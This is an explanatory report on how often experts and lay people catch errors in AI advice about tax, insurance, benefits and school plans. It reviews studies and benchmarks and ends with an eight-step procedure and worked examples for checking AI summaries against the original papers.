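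Experts may distrust AI because they remember older, weaker models, but this is the least tested of these explanations. An expert who caught a chatbot inventing sources in 2023 might reasonably have stopped using it for research and never tried a better one. Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues make this plausible, because participants relied less on a machine after seeing it make mistakes. But those participants were judging the same machine that had made the mistakes, not a newer one.

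The studies of experts offer little evidence that a bad reputation leads them to underweight AI's advice. Only 10% of the caseworkers had negative views of chatbots, and how often they used chatbots was only weakly related to their scores. Only 16% of the radiologists who answered a closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate, so its reputation is unlikely to explain why they underweighted it. Researchers could test the idea by showing some experts, but not others, an old model's mistakes on their own kind of work, then measuring how often each group accepts right and wrong answers from a current model.

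### When expertise helps

Expertise protects people from some wrong advice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists who received a wrong suggestion were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper difference. Nine readers examined brain scans from 20 patients, with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), sometimes falsely.

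The AI placed false marks on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI, but only 23% of the time with the false marks. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the study gives a poor estimate of how much experience helps. It may also be easier to dismiss a mark in the wrong spot than to notice a cancer the AI left unmarked, because with a mark the reader knows where to look.

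The largest body of evidence that expertise helps comes from software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. A senior engineer using an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner, while an accountant who knew exactly what a script had to check could count as an expert without knowing how to program.

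Anthropic also used the model to judge whether the user had achieved their goal. It counted a success as verified only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's explicit confirmation. It then compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group.

| Outcome | Novices | More experienced users |
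|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Session abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate level, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring much of the benefit. Knowledge of programming made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. This fits with users making about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

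More expert users also let the agent do more per instruction, typically 12 actions for an expert and five for a novice. People who rely more on an agent can therefore also get better results, perhaps because experts give clearer instructions or know which jobs the agent can handle.

The evidence is weaker because the same model family powered the agent and rated the sessions. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify and by whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse. A session that went badly for other reasons might therefore have made its user look like a novice. Users who asked for tests would also have looked more expert, and their successes would have been more likely to count as verified because tests leave evidence. The smaller gap in partial success, 77% against 91–92%, is less affected by this testing problem, but it still depends on how the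 model interpreted the session.

A successful session also doesn't mean that the user accepted the right outputs. An expert might succeed by catching the agent's mistakes, or by giving instructions so precise that it makes few. Anthropic's figures for sessions that ran into trouble come closest to separating the two, because something had already gone wrong in those sessions. Experts recovered from trouble more often. But the figures exclude errors that nobody noticed, the kind that misled the caseworkers and radiologists. A test with planted errors, run by someone other than the agent's maker, could show whether experts catch more of those if it measured people's knowledge beforehand.

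## Whether non-experts catch errors about insurance, tax and school papers

Caseworkers and radiologists at least know their field. The homeowner with the leaking pipe has to judge an AI summary of a policy that few people read and many would misunderstand. Their risk depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often they notice. With p and d as in the rule for checking,

share of answers that are wrong and accepted = (1 − p)(1 − d)

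If an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong and the reader catches half of those errors, the reader accepts a wrong answer 5% of the time. The result is the same if the AI gets 5% wrong and the reader catches none. Several organisations have tested how often AI tools are wrong about taxes, benefits and insurance, but there is very little evidence on how often ordinary readers notice.

### How often AI tools are wrong

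The most recent scores are for questions about food benefits. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on SNAP, the programme in the caseworker experiment, using 459 scenarios, such as a person asking whether they must report a cut in their working hours. Policy experts validated the criteria for a good answer. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 74.9%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 69.8% and GPT-6 Sol 56.6%.

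Vals AI weights its scores by criterion, so an answer can presumably lose marks for leaving out a deadline even if everything in it is true. A score of 77% therefore doesn't mean that 23% of the answers contained a false statement. Households may get worse answers than the models gave in these tests. The models could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 30 minutes on each test. Few people would wait that long, and Vals AI notes that many of the best models aren't free.

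Follow-up questions raised scores much more than web search did. In a study that Vals AI published in June 2026, 12 models averaged 28.2% when they had to answer immediately without searching the web. Web search raised the average to 32.7%, follow-up questions to 52.7%, and the two together to 58.4%. The best model scored 68.1% with both, about nine points below the best score in October.

According to PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* (2026), The New York Times gave eight fictional tax cases to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The chatbots got the refund or the amount owed wrong by an average of more than $2,000, even when they had all the necessary forms. PYMNTS doesn't name the model versions. TaxSlayer wrote the cases, and it sells tax-filing services, so it had an interest in the chatbots doing badly. The average also doesn't show how many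 returns were wrong, because a chatbot that was $16,000 out on one case and right on the other seven would have the same average as one that was $2,000 out on all eight.

Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a test by the personal finance site NerdWallet for the 2026 tax season. Three testers each put seven questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity, for a total of 63 transcripts. The chatbots got nearly everything right on three questions from a practice quiz for tax professionals. They did worse on four open-ended questions from fictional filers, who gave some of their details only when asked. They sometimes told the filer to file in the wrong state or suggested an electric vehicle credit that no longer existed.

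NerdWallet doesn't give an overall error rate, and companies whose products it features pay it for advertising. Woock thinks the fictional filers would probably have been fine, because tax software or an accountant would have caught most of the errors before filing. All three chatbots have probably changed since, so neither tax test is a guide to today's error rates.

In late 2025, the UK consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* doesn't name the versions tested, but reports that every tool made repeated factual errors. One question was how to invest a £25,000 annual Isa allowance, although the allowance for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing the full £25,000, while Gemini,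 Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure.

The highest error rate comes from a test of Google's AI answers about insurance. Kiplinger's *Google's AI Overview Is Wrong About Life Insurance 57% of the Time* reports that experts found errors in 57% of the answers about life insurance and 13% of those about Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The test appears to come from Choice Mutual, an insurance agency that benefits if people distrust free answers. It also seems to have defined errors broadly. For example, the experts marked one answer wrong for saying that Medicare "does not typically cover hearing aids" instead of saying that it doesn't cover them.

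Most of these tests used general questions, whereas the homeowner gives the agent a document to read. In *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) studied a closer case, a browser tool that used GPT-4o to explain websites' privacy policies. They found problems in 60 of the tool's 368 chat responses (16%). GPT-4o is now old, and a privacy policy isn't an insurance policy, but both are long legal documents that few customers read.

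### False statements and missing conditions

An answer can mislead people by including something false or by leaving out a condition that changes what they should do. The tests found examples of both:

| Subject | False or misleading statement | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| US tax | A standard deduction that was wrong by nearly $3,000 | The April filing deadline, in advice to a first-time filer |
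| US insurance | A suggestion that people over 85 could buy a type of life insurance not sold to them | The penalty for joining Medicare's drug plan late |
| UK broadband | A claim that customers could leave any slow contract without penalty | The fact that only some providers had joined the scheme that allows this |

The broadband example shows how omitting a condition can make a statement false, because only customers of providers that joined the scheme have the right to leave.

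When an AI explains a document, it may leave out information much more often than it invents it. In Freiberger and colleagues' study, the tool left out relevant information in 12 responses, and another 13 were incomplete because it had loaded only part of the policy. Five responses contained hallucinations, and another 12 repeated the policy's reassuring, marketing-like language. The remaining problems were mostly generic answers, misunderstood questions and limits on what the tool could read.

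A missing condition is harder to find than a false statement because the reader has no sentence to check. A homeowner who is told that the policy excludes burst pipes can search it for "burst". But if the agent says the policy covers water damage and leaves out the exclusion for slow leaks, the homeowner will only look for that exclusion if they already know or suspect it exists.

Even professionals miss many omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-written clinical notes, cites research in which physicians reviewed notes without the source document and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. Homeowners reading a summary of their insurance policy would probably catch a smaller share of the missing conditions, because they know less about what a policy should contain than physicians know about clinical notes. They could catch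 more by comparing the summary with the policy, if they understood the policy.

The person asking can also leave out an important fact. In a pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), 16 Chinese undergraduates read about a civil court case for two minutes. They then wrote from memory to a legal assistant, asking whether the claim would succeed. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key details, while the eight students with no legal training included 68.1% in messages of similar length.

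People who don't know that a fact matters may leave it out and then fail to notice that the answer ignores it. The homeowner might write only that a pipe leaked, because they don't know that insurers treat a burst and a slow drip differently. The agent could then give an answer that is correct only for a burst pipe, when theirs had a slow drip. This may partly explain why follow-up questions helped so much in the SNAP study.

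The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) also warns that policyholders who accept a wrong "no coverage" answer from an AI may never file a claim. The argument is sound, although the firm uses it as a reason to consult a coverage lawyer and so has an interest in making it.

### Whether people understand the policy itself

In the experiment on conservation news described earlier, people who could read the full article caught about three-quarters of the AI's wrong answers. Checking an AI's answer against an insurance policy is much harder. In an undated test by Which?, even a retired insurance professional and volunteers with legal training struggled with policy wording.

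The best evidence comes from *Read But Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 2,500 US homeowners. The researchers described losses involving earthquakes, falls, a collapsed deck and an electrical fire, and asked how likely a typical policy was to cover them. Some participants answered from general knowledge, while others also saw the relevant excerpts from the most common US homeowners' policy. All seven main cases had a clear answer.

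Reading the policy made people less accurate in three of the seven cases, by about 18 to 33 percentage points. It made no significant difference in a fourth and improved accuracy in the other three. Between about 20% and 72% of the people who saw the policy answered accurately, depending on the case. People who saw the policy were also more confident than those who hadn't.

Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that many people stopped reading too soon. Where the text made people less accurate, the start of the excerpt pointed to the wrong answer and a later part reversed it. This is speculative, because the survey doesn't show whether people stopped reading or read on and misunderstood. But policies often grant broad cover first and restrict it afterwards, so the homeowner could easily find "we cover water damage" and miss the exclusion for slow leaks.

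The results also suggest how good a reader has to be for a check to pay off. Suppose the homeowner decides independently whether the policy covers the leak, rejects the agent's report whenever the two disagree, and is equally likely to be right whether the agent is right or wrong. If the homeowner's accuracy is x, then d is x and the chance of rejecting a right report is 1 − x. With the figures from the first insurance example, checking costs less than accepting when

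0.05 × x × $4,000 > $15 + 0.95 × (1 − x) × $200

This holds when x is above about 53%, so a homeowner who is right 72% of the time should check. One who is right 20% of the time would lose more by rejecting correct reports than they would save by catching wrong ones. The comparison is rough because survey participants rated how likely cover was rather than choosing whether to accept or reject a report. A homeowner who tends to misread the same clauses as the agent would also catch fewer of its errors.

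People who find policies this hard may be bad at finding an AI agent's errors, but they may still be better off with its reading than with their own. An agent that is right 90% of the time would beat the participants' average in all seven of Schwarcz and colleagues' cases. The researchers also used AI systems to confirm their own expert answers, and in one case OpenAI's o3 found coverage issues that they hadn't noticed at first.

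Schwarcz and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that homeowners with more insurance knowledge or higher incomes gave more accurate answers. People who read difficult documents at work may therefore still misinterpret their own policies.

### What people notice in AI answers

No published experiment appears to have counted the errors lay people find when they check AI summaries of their own insurance policies, tax returns or school forms. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the related question of what people do when a company's or public body's AI gives them a wrong answer, and found that direct studies are rare.

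Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between scepticism, verification and reliance. A sceptical homeowner suspects that an answer is wrong. Verifying the answer means comparing it with another source, which may not reveal an error. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, so when people accept a wrong answer, the studies often can't show whether they suspected nothing, suspected an error but didn't check, or checked and missed it.

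In one of the reviewed studies, Liu and others examined how people miss errors by giving 77 people an AI model with plausible false information inserted into its responses. The tasks included summarising an article. People who relied on the AI too much often skipped reading the material first, copied whole paragraphs, and accepted false information even after hesitating over it. A homeowner can therefore doubt a sentence the AI wrote and still use it.

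The 22 participants in Freiberger and colleagues' privacy study noticed some kinds of problem more easily than others. They usually spotted when the tool had misunderstood their question and corrected it by asking again. Some found its reassuring language irritating, and some were frustrated when it left out specific details they wanted.

The researchers judged the five hallucinations mostly harmless and easy to identify, but didn't count how many participants identified them. They thought people who trusted the tool uncritically were most at risk. The complaints about missing details came from people who knew what they were looking for, so they don't show how often others failed to notice an omission.

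In a large medical trial from Oxford, Blanchard and colleagues tested how well the public can use AI when no errors have been planted in its answers. The 1,298 participants worked through ten scenarios, deciding what condition a patient might have and what care to seek. Working alone, the AI models identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified relevant conditions less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people using their ordinary resources.

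Unnoticed AI errors can't easily explain most of the gap in identifying conditions, because the models were nearly always right when they worked alone. People may have left out symptoms or ignored correct suggestions. People who use an AI for household papers could likewise get far worse results than its benchmark score. The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are old, and newer models may ask better questions.

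People with access to an AI's answer may also stop admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the second experiment, participants playing for money earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

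| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the first three experiments in the table and in experiment 3, people chose whether to ask for advice. In experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically, and the results were much the same. Access to the AI also made people more confident and less accurate. In experiment 2, without money at stake, confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 and accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. With money at stake, people asked for advice less often and were right more often, but they were still right less often than people without AI.

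Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI's advice can't have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way to know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would fail. Stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to good answers could reasonably have expected another. The experiments are better evidence that people don't recognise when a question is unusually hard for AI than that they are foolish to ask AI such questions.

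Participants also couldn't look up the film, whereas the homeowner can open the policy. But the homeowner can still do the equivalent of answering "I don't know" by waiting for the insurer's reply before deciding whether the damage is covered. If a confident answer from the agent makes people less willing to wait, they may order repairs without ever deciding that the agent was reliable enough.

People's ratings of advice are poor evidence of whether they can detect errors. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 US adults rated personal finance advice written in the style of an AI, a financial planner or an online forum. The facts, numbers, main reasoning and recommendations were the same in all three styles.

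Participants rated the planner's style better than the AI's on nine of ten measures, including how likely the advice was to mislead someone or do financial harm. The differences were small to moderate and mostly remained when the advice had no label. Since the content was the same, participants were responding to the writing. The experiment included no errors to find, so it can't show whether a professional style would hide them. The ratings do give a reason to test that.

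Clearer writing can also help people understand. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical research and three that GPT-5.2 had personalised after a conversation with the reader. They answered comprehension questions better after the AI summaries. However, the AI summaries always came second, and the conversation gave people extra time with the subject, so the personalised writing may not explain the whole improvement.

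Readers can understand a summary and still miss its errors. If a sentence omits an exclusion, a reader who understands it perfectly will remember the wrong rule. Chan and colleagues' participants rated how faithful the summaries seemed. The researchers checked faithfulness separately and found that personalising the summaries could introduce hallucinations.

*Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* found a similar contrast between clarity and fidelity in summaries of brain and spine scan reports. Of 118 patient responses, 26% expressed confidence in understanding the original report, compared with 98% for the AI summary. Radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries represented the findings "extremely" or "very" well. The other 17% weren't necessarily wrong, but patients felt they understood nearly all the summaries, so their confidence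 couldn't have helped them identify the weaker ones.

These studies suggest that people notice errors that conflict with something they already know. Woock similarly argues that someone who lives in Minnesota will notice if a chatbot tells them to file taxes in Mississippi. The same person may not know what the standard deduction should be. By this reasoning, the homeowner would notice if the agent described the wrong room but not if it left out an exclusion.

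Researchers could test this at little cost by planting three kinds of error in summaries: a false statement about the household, one about the policy, and a missing exclusion. If 100 readers each saw a summary with one missing exclusion and 30% noticed it, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether homeowners find most missing exclusions or only a minority.

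### Special education plans and school forms

There is even less evidence on school papers. In the United States, a child who qualifies for special education has an individualized education program (IEP), which sets out the child's goals and the services the school will provide. A parent might ask an AI to summarise the IEP before a meeting with the school.

Research on AI and individualized education programs (IEPs) has looked at the people who write them. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that drafts goals for preschool IEPs in Taiwan from interviews between parents and teachers. The system is meant to reduce educators' workload, and experts review its drafts field by field as part of the project. Drafting and reviewing a plan are different tasks from a parent checking a summary of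 a finished one. There appears to be no published test of whether parents can find errors in such summaries, and no evidence for estimating how often they would.

Parents would probably notice a false statement about their child more easily than an omission. Suppose a plan gives a child 30 minutes of individual speech therapy twice a week until January, when the school will review it. A parent would quickly notice a summary that wrongly listed a hearing problem. If the summary gave the therapy correctly but left out the January review, the parent could easily miss the omission and might not prepare for the meeting at which the school decides whether to continue the therapy.

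On ordinary school forms, the parent often knows more than the AI or the school. A parent can check the allergy line on a trip form against what they know about their child, but the same parent may not notice that the AI has left out a condition for a refund. Whether parents catch errors may therefore depend more on the particular line than on the type of form, although nobody seems to have tested this.

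### Why people who distrust AI may still not check it

Many people use AI for household matters without trusting it very much. In a Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults in September 2025, more than half used AI to search the web. About half of these users trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. Laughlin reports that about one in six always or often relied on AI for financial advice and just over one in ten for legal advice.

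Use of AI for taxes also seems to be growing. PYMNTS cites an Adobe survey in which about a quarter of US workers planned to use AI to help file their taxes in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. Adobe sells AI tools for working with documents, and people don't always do what they plan. Help with filing could also range from sorting receipts to calculating the tax.

Neither figure measures how many people check the answers. The KPMG and University of Melbourne survey mentioned earlier found that unchecked use was common, but it covered work rather than household papers.

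Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, analysed 153 reports from Reddit users who had used AI legal advice for real problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several AI models, and some asked a Reddit community to look at the advice before they acted. Most reports didn't mention any checking.

Owens and colleagues conclude that people usually act on such advice because it sounds like a lawyer's and reassures them. The accounts can't fully support that conclusion, because someone may check an answer and not mention it in a post. People who write about their legal problems on Reddit may also differ from those who don't. The study is still useful evidence that many people describe acting on AI advice without presenting a check as an important part of what happened.

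The checks people report may also be weak. In the Which? test, all the tools gave a misleading answer about compensation for delayed flights, so comparing them would only have made the user more confident. Vals AI similarly found that stronger and weaker models tended to struggle with the same stages of the SNAP process.

People can distrust AI and still have a good reason not to check. Suppose two people, Dan and Eve, each get AI advice about a tax deduction, and a mistake would cost them $500. A check takes $10 worth of time and never leads either of them to reject right advice. Dan trusts the AI 95% and would find 60% of its errors. Eve trusts it only 70%, but she can't follow the tax rules and would find 5% of its errors:

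| Person | Trust in the AI | Detection rate | Average loss that a check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 95% | 60% | 0.05 × 0.60 × $500 = $15 |
| Eve | 70% | 5% | 0.30 × 0.05 × $500 = $7.50 |

Dan should check the AI's advice and Eve shouldn't, even though Eve trusts the AI much less. If both estimates are right, the expected loss from accepting the advice is $150 for Eve and $25 for Dan. Eve needs somebody who can find an error, but an accountant might charge more than $150.

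Professional help is often too expensive or hard to get. Owens and colleagues cite a Legal Services Corporation estimate that low-income Americans get too little help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems. People in that position may have to choose between doubtful AI advice and no advice.

General distrust of AI, like a general warning, doesn't help people identify which sentence to check. Someone who thinks AI makes many mistakes may still find every line of a policy summary equally plausible.

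Finally, people use these tools to get something done. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom stop to judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. A homeowner who would say in a survey that they don't trust AI may be thinking about the wet floor, the repair firm and the claim deadline when the agent's answer arrives, and a confident sentence about water damage won't prompt them to check it.

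## How to check an AI summary of personal papers

The procedure below is for a reader who distrusts an AI summary but finds every line equally plausible, so doesn't know which to check. It requires the original papers but no special training. Researchers have tested parts of it, but there appears to be no published test of the whole procedure.

### The eight steps

1. List the claims that would change a decision. Checking every sentence takes too long, so start with those that affect money, a deadline, a legal right or someone's care. If you mistake an important claim for a detail, you will never check it.
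2. Find the passage behind each claim. If the AI invented a statement, there will be no passage to find. This step can't reveal a condition that appears somewhere else.
3. Compare the amounts, dates and names, then small words such as "not", "only", "if", "unless" and "up to". One of these can reverse a sentence or turn a possibility into a promise. The comparison won't help if you misunderstand the passage itself.
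4. Search the original for exclusions, conditions and deadlines that the summary leaves out. Read the pages headed "Exclusions" or "Your duties" and anything added at the end. If the papers come every year, compare them with last year's to see whether one is missing. You can still miss a condition that uses unfamiliar words.
5. Confirm that each rule is current and applies where you live, using an official website. An AI may give last year's tax limit or another state's law, and your own papers often won't show the mistake. You may still overlook a rule you have never heard of.
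6. Add up the totals again. This finds arithmetic mistakes, but a total can be correct for an incomplete list.
7. Ask the insurer, tax authority or school in writing about anything still unclear. Give the facts, quote the passage and ask a specific question. The reply can be wrong, and it won't allow for facts you left out, but you will have a record of it.
8. Accept the summary, correct it, or take the question to a professional. Professional help makes sense when you have found the right passage, still can't tell what it means, and could lose more than the advice costs.

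Step 4 takes the most patience, but readers who skip it catch far fewer errors. Suppose 40% of the serious errors in AI summaries are false statements and 60% are omissions. A reader who catches 80% of the false statements but never looks for omissions finds only 32% of the serious errors. Finding half of the omissions as well would raise that to 62%.

### Evidence for going back to the text

The check with the best evidence behind it is finding the source passage for a claim. In *Traceable Text* (2024), Kambhamettu, Flores and Head tested a display that links each phrase of an AI summary to the matching passage in a patient's medical notes. When the summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, the twenty participants answered 12.5% of questions correctly without the links and 70% with them. When the summaries contained no errors, the scores were 75% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically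 significant.

The study was small, with about 40 answers for each display, and the researchers used deliberately tricky questions. The links also took people to the passages, whereas a policyholder may have to search forty pages. But the result suggests that many people miss a contradiction even when they have the original, unless something directs them to the right line.

It makes sense to begin with the claims that matter, because checking everything this way would be slow. Doctors who checked the summaries and links for Kambhamettu and colleagues typically needed 10 to 25 minutes for a 150-word summary of a 300-word note.

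Readers who check a summary against their papers will probably find more claims that the papers neither confirm nor contradict than claims that the papers contradict. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 AI summaries of news articles. On average, 2.5% of a summary's sentences contradicted the article, and another 14.7% contained something it neither confirmed nor contradicted. An AI model made these ratings, and household papers may differ from news. A claim that the papers don't support could be invented or could be true general knowledge, so the reader should treat it as unconfirmed and look it up or ask.

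A checklist can help readers find omissions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) notes that even legal professionals have difficulty finding them without a full list of the relevant facts, and proposes software that would compare the summary with such a list. Before reading the summary, a homeowner can make a rough checklist with headings for what the policy covers, what it excludes, the limits, the deductible, the deadlines and the owner's duties. If the summary has nothing under one of these headings, the owner knows what to look for in the policy.

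Going back to the text doesn't have to take longer. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), a Harvard discussion paper, describes an experiment with 206 law students in early 2022. The students read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. Some had a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some had AI highlighting in the text, and others had both or neither.

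Students with highlighting alone averaged just under 16 minutes, about 30% less than the 22 minutes for students without AI. The summary alone made no significant difference to the time, and adding it to the highlighting reduced the time saved. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

This suggests that an aid that keeps people working in the document can save time without making them less accurate. It doesn't show whether highlighting helps people catch errors, because the researchers used only summaries that two lawyers had judged ready to publish. It's also unclear why the students were faster, since highlighting didn't improve their accuracy on questions whose answers it marked. Thomson Reuters supplied the tool, which it uses commercially, and employed two of the researchers.

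Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which people did review AI summaries for correctness. The same kind of highlighting cut the average time per complaint from 148 seconds to 83. But the trial had only two reviewers and didn't measure how many errors they missed. The reviewers also said the highlighting made them trust the summaries more, which could be a problem if a summary is wrong.

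In the conservation news experiment described earlier, people who saw source passages caught about twice as large a share of the AI's wrong answers as people who saw its explanations.

### A homeowners' policy with a missing condition

The names, wording and figures in this case and the next two are invented.

The agent's summary of the homeowner's policy reads: "The policy covers sudden water damage from plumbing, including the leak under your sink. Your deductible is $1,000." The repairs will cost $4,000, so the owner expects the insurer to pay $3,000.

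Page 14 of the policy reads: "We cover sudden and accidental discharge of water from a plumbing system." The first page gives the deductible as $1,000. The owner has found a passage that supports the general rule and confirmed the deductible. A careful owner might question the word "sudden", but one who thinks of any leak as sudden would find nothing wrong.

The error shows up in step 4. Under "Exclusions" on page 22, the policy reads: "We do not cover loss caused by repeated seepage over 14 days or more, unless the seepage was hidden and unknown to you." The owner put a bucket under the pipe in March and the floor gave way in June, so the leak had lasted far longer than 14 days and the owner knew about it.

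The owner should have the pipe fixed and write to the insurer before ordering the floor repairs: "The pipe under my kitchen sink dripped from March, and I put a bucket under it. The floor gave way on 2 June. Does the exclusion on page 22 apply, and does the policy cover any part of the damage?" The letter includes the two facts the answer depends on, neither of which was in the summary.

Someone who searched the policy only for "leak" would miss the exclusion, which uses the word "seepage". Someone else might find it but take "unknown to you" to mean that they didn't know the floor was rotting. A neighbour whose pipe leaked unseen inside a wall could make the opposite mistake, reading only as far as "14 days or more" and giving up a valid claim.

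### A tax return with a missing income form

Maria has a job in the United States and also designs posters for one client. She gives an agent a folder of tax forms and asks it to prepare her return. The client reported paying her $4,800 on a 1099, a form for income other than wages. The form isn't in the folder because the client emailed it to an address she no longer uses.

| Income | Last year's return | Agent's summary for this year |
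|---|---|---|
| Wages | $56,400 | $58,200 |
| Bank interest | $590 | $640 |
| Design work | $4,350 | None |
| Total | $61,340 | $58,840 |

Maria finds the error by comparing each line with last year's return, as step 4 recommends. Checking the summary against her folder wouldn't reveal it, because the missing form was never there. Each of the agent's figures matches a form, and the total is correct for the forms it had. Comparing only the totals with last year's would reveal less, because her pay rise hides part of the gap and the total is only 4% lower.

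Mendlowitz recommends the same check to tax preparers in *The Top 12 Mistakes in Tax Return Preparation*, advising them to account for every 1099 item from the previous year. Maria should ask the client for another copy of the 1099 and correct the return. If that income is taxed at 30%, the agent's version understates her tax by $1,440.

If Maria had started working for this client only this year, last year's return wouldn't show that a form was missing, so she would need to check her bank deposits. She could also notice the missing income but wrongly decide it was too small to report. Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* describes a taxpayer who got into trouble after a chatbot wrongly told them they didn't have to report cryptocurrency income under $3,000. Checking the rule with the tax authority (step 5) would guard against that mistake.

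### A special education plan with a promised service

Leo is eight and has a special education plan (IEP). His mother asks an AI to summarise it before a meeting with the school. One line of the summary reads, "Leo will have a classroom aide for 60 minutes a day." The plan reads, "The school will provide a classroom aide for 60 minutes a day if Leo scores below the 25th percentile on the November reading assessment."

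Leo's mother will find this error at step 3 if she compares the small words as well as the number. The 60 minutes are correct, but the summary leaves out the "if" and everything after it. Someone who believed the summary might not ask about the assessment, or might wait for an aide who never comes.

A parent could also notice the condition but misunderstand it. Scoring below the 25th percentile means doing worse than about three-quarters of the children in the comparison group. A parent who thought it meant getting fewer than 25% of the answers right might expect Leo not to qualify because he usually gets 40% right, but a score of 40% could still be below the 25th percentile.

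Leo's mother should ask the school in writing when he will take the assessment, when she will hear the result and when the aide would start. CADRE's *A Parent's Guide to Using AI for Advocacy In Special Education* (2026), a federally funded US guide, tells parents that they always have the right to ask for written responses. She might ask her state's Parent Training and Information Center or a lawyer whether the school may legally make the aide conditional at all.

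### The errors in Blattman's tax case study

The economist Chris Blattman, a former tax accountant, used Claude to prepare taxes and recorded what went wrong. *What AI Got Wrong* (Blattman, 2026) illustrates the errors with fictional taxpayers. According to Mihail Velikov's website, which has summaries of Blattman's articles, mistakes in reading PDFs affected about one document in ten, and about half of those mistakes could have mattered. In two cases the AI made up plausible amounts.

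The table lists the main kinds of error and what a taxpayer would need to find them.

| Error | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount copied from a PDF | The original form |
| Invented mortgage interest | The lender's statement |
| Income form missed in an email search | Last year's list of payers |
| Trips an employer had paid for, listed as consulting costs | A 180% rise in travel costs since last year, and the taxpayer's knowledge of the trips |
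| Donation entered under the wrong year | A 22% fall in itemized deductions since last year |
| Card payments wrongly classed as medical expenses | Receipts and the rules on medical expenses |

Blattman's *Compilation, Categorization, and Multi-Year Review* explains that comparison with last year's return exposed the errors in travel and donations. The comparison would have helped much less with the mortgage interest, because the invented figure was within the normal range, and a taxpayer who only checked whether it looked reasonable would have accepted it.

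Blattman concludes that catching the errors takes domain knowledge. That seems too strong if it means knowledge of tax law. Anyone can compare an amount with the form it came from, and anyone with last year's return can look for a missing payer. For the trips, the taxpayer can start from the rise in costs, but they also have to know who paid for each trip and that they can't deduct a cost their employer has repaid.

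An AI can also help by marking items it is unsure about. At first, Blattman's system had to label each card payment as either a qualifying expense or not. When it could also answer "uncertain" and leave the decision to the taxpayer, the share of false positives fell from 10% to 5%.

In *Workflow Overview*, Blattman estimates that AI cuts the work from 12 hours to six, including human checks. These figures come from one person's system, so they don't show error rates or time savings for taxpayers in general. He recommends an accountant for a taxpayer with foreign income and a rental property.

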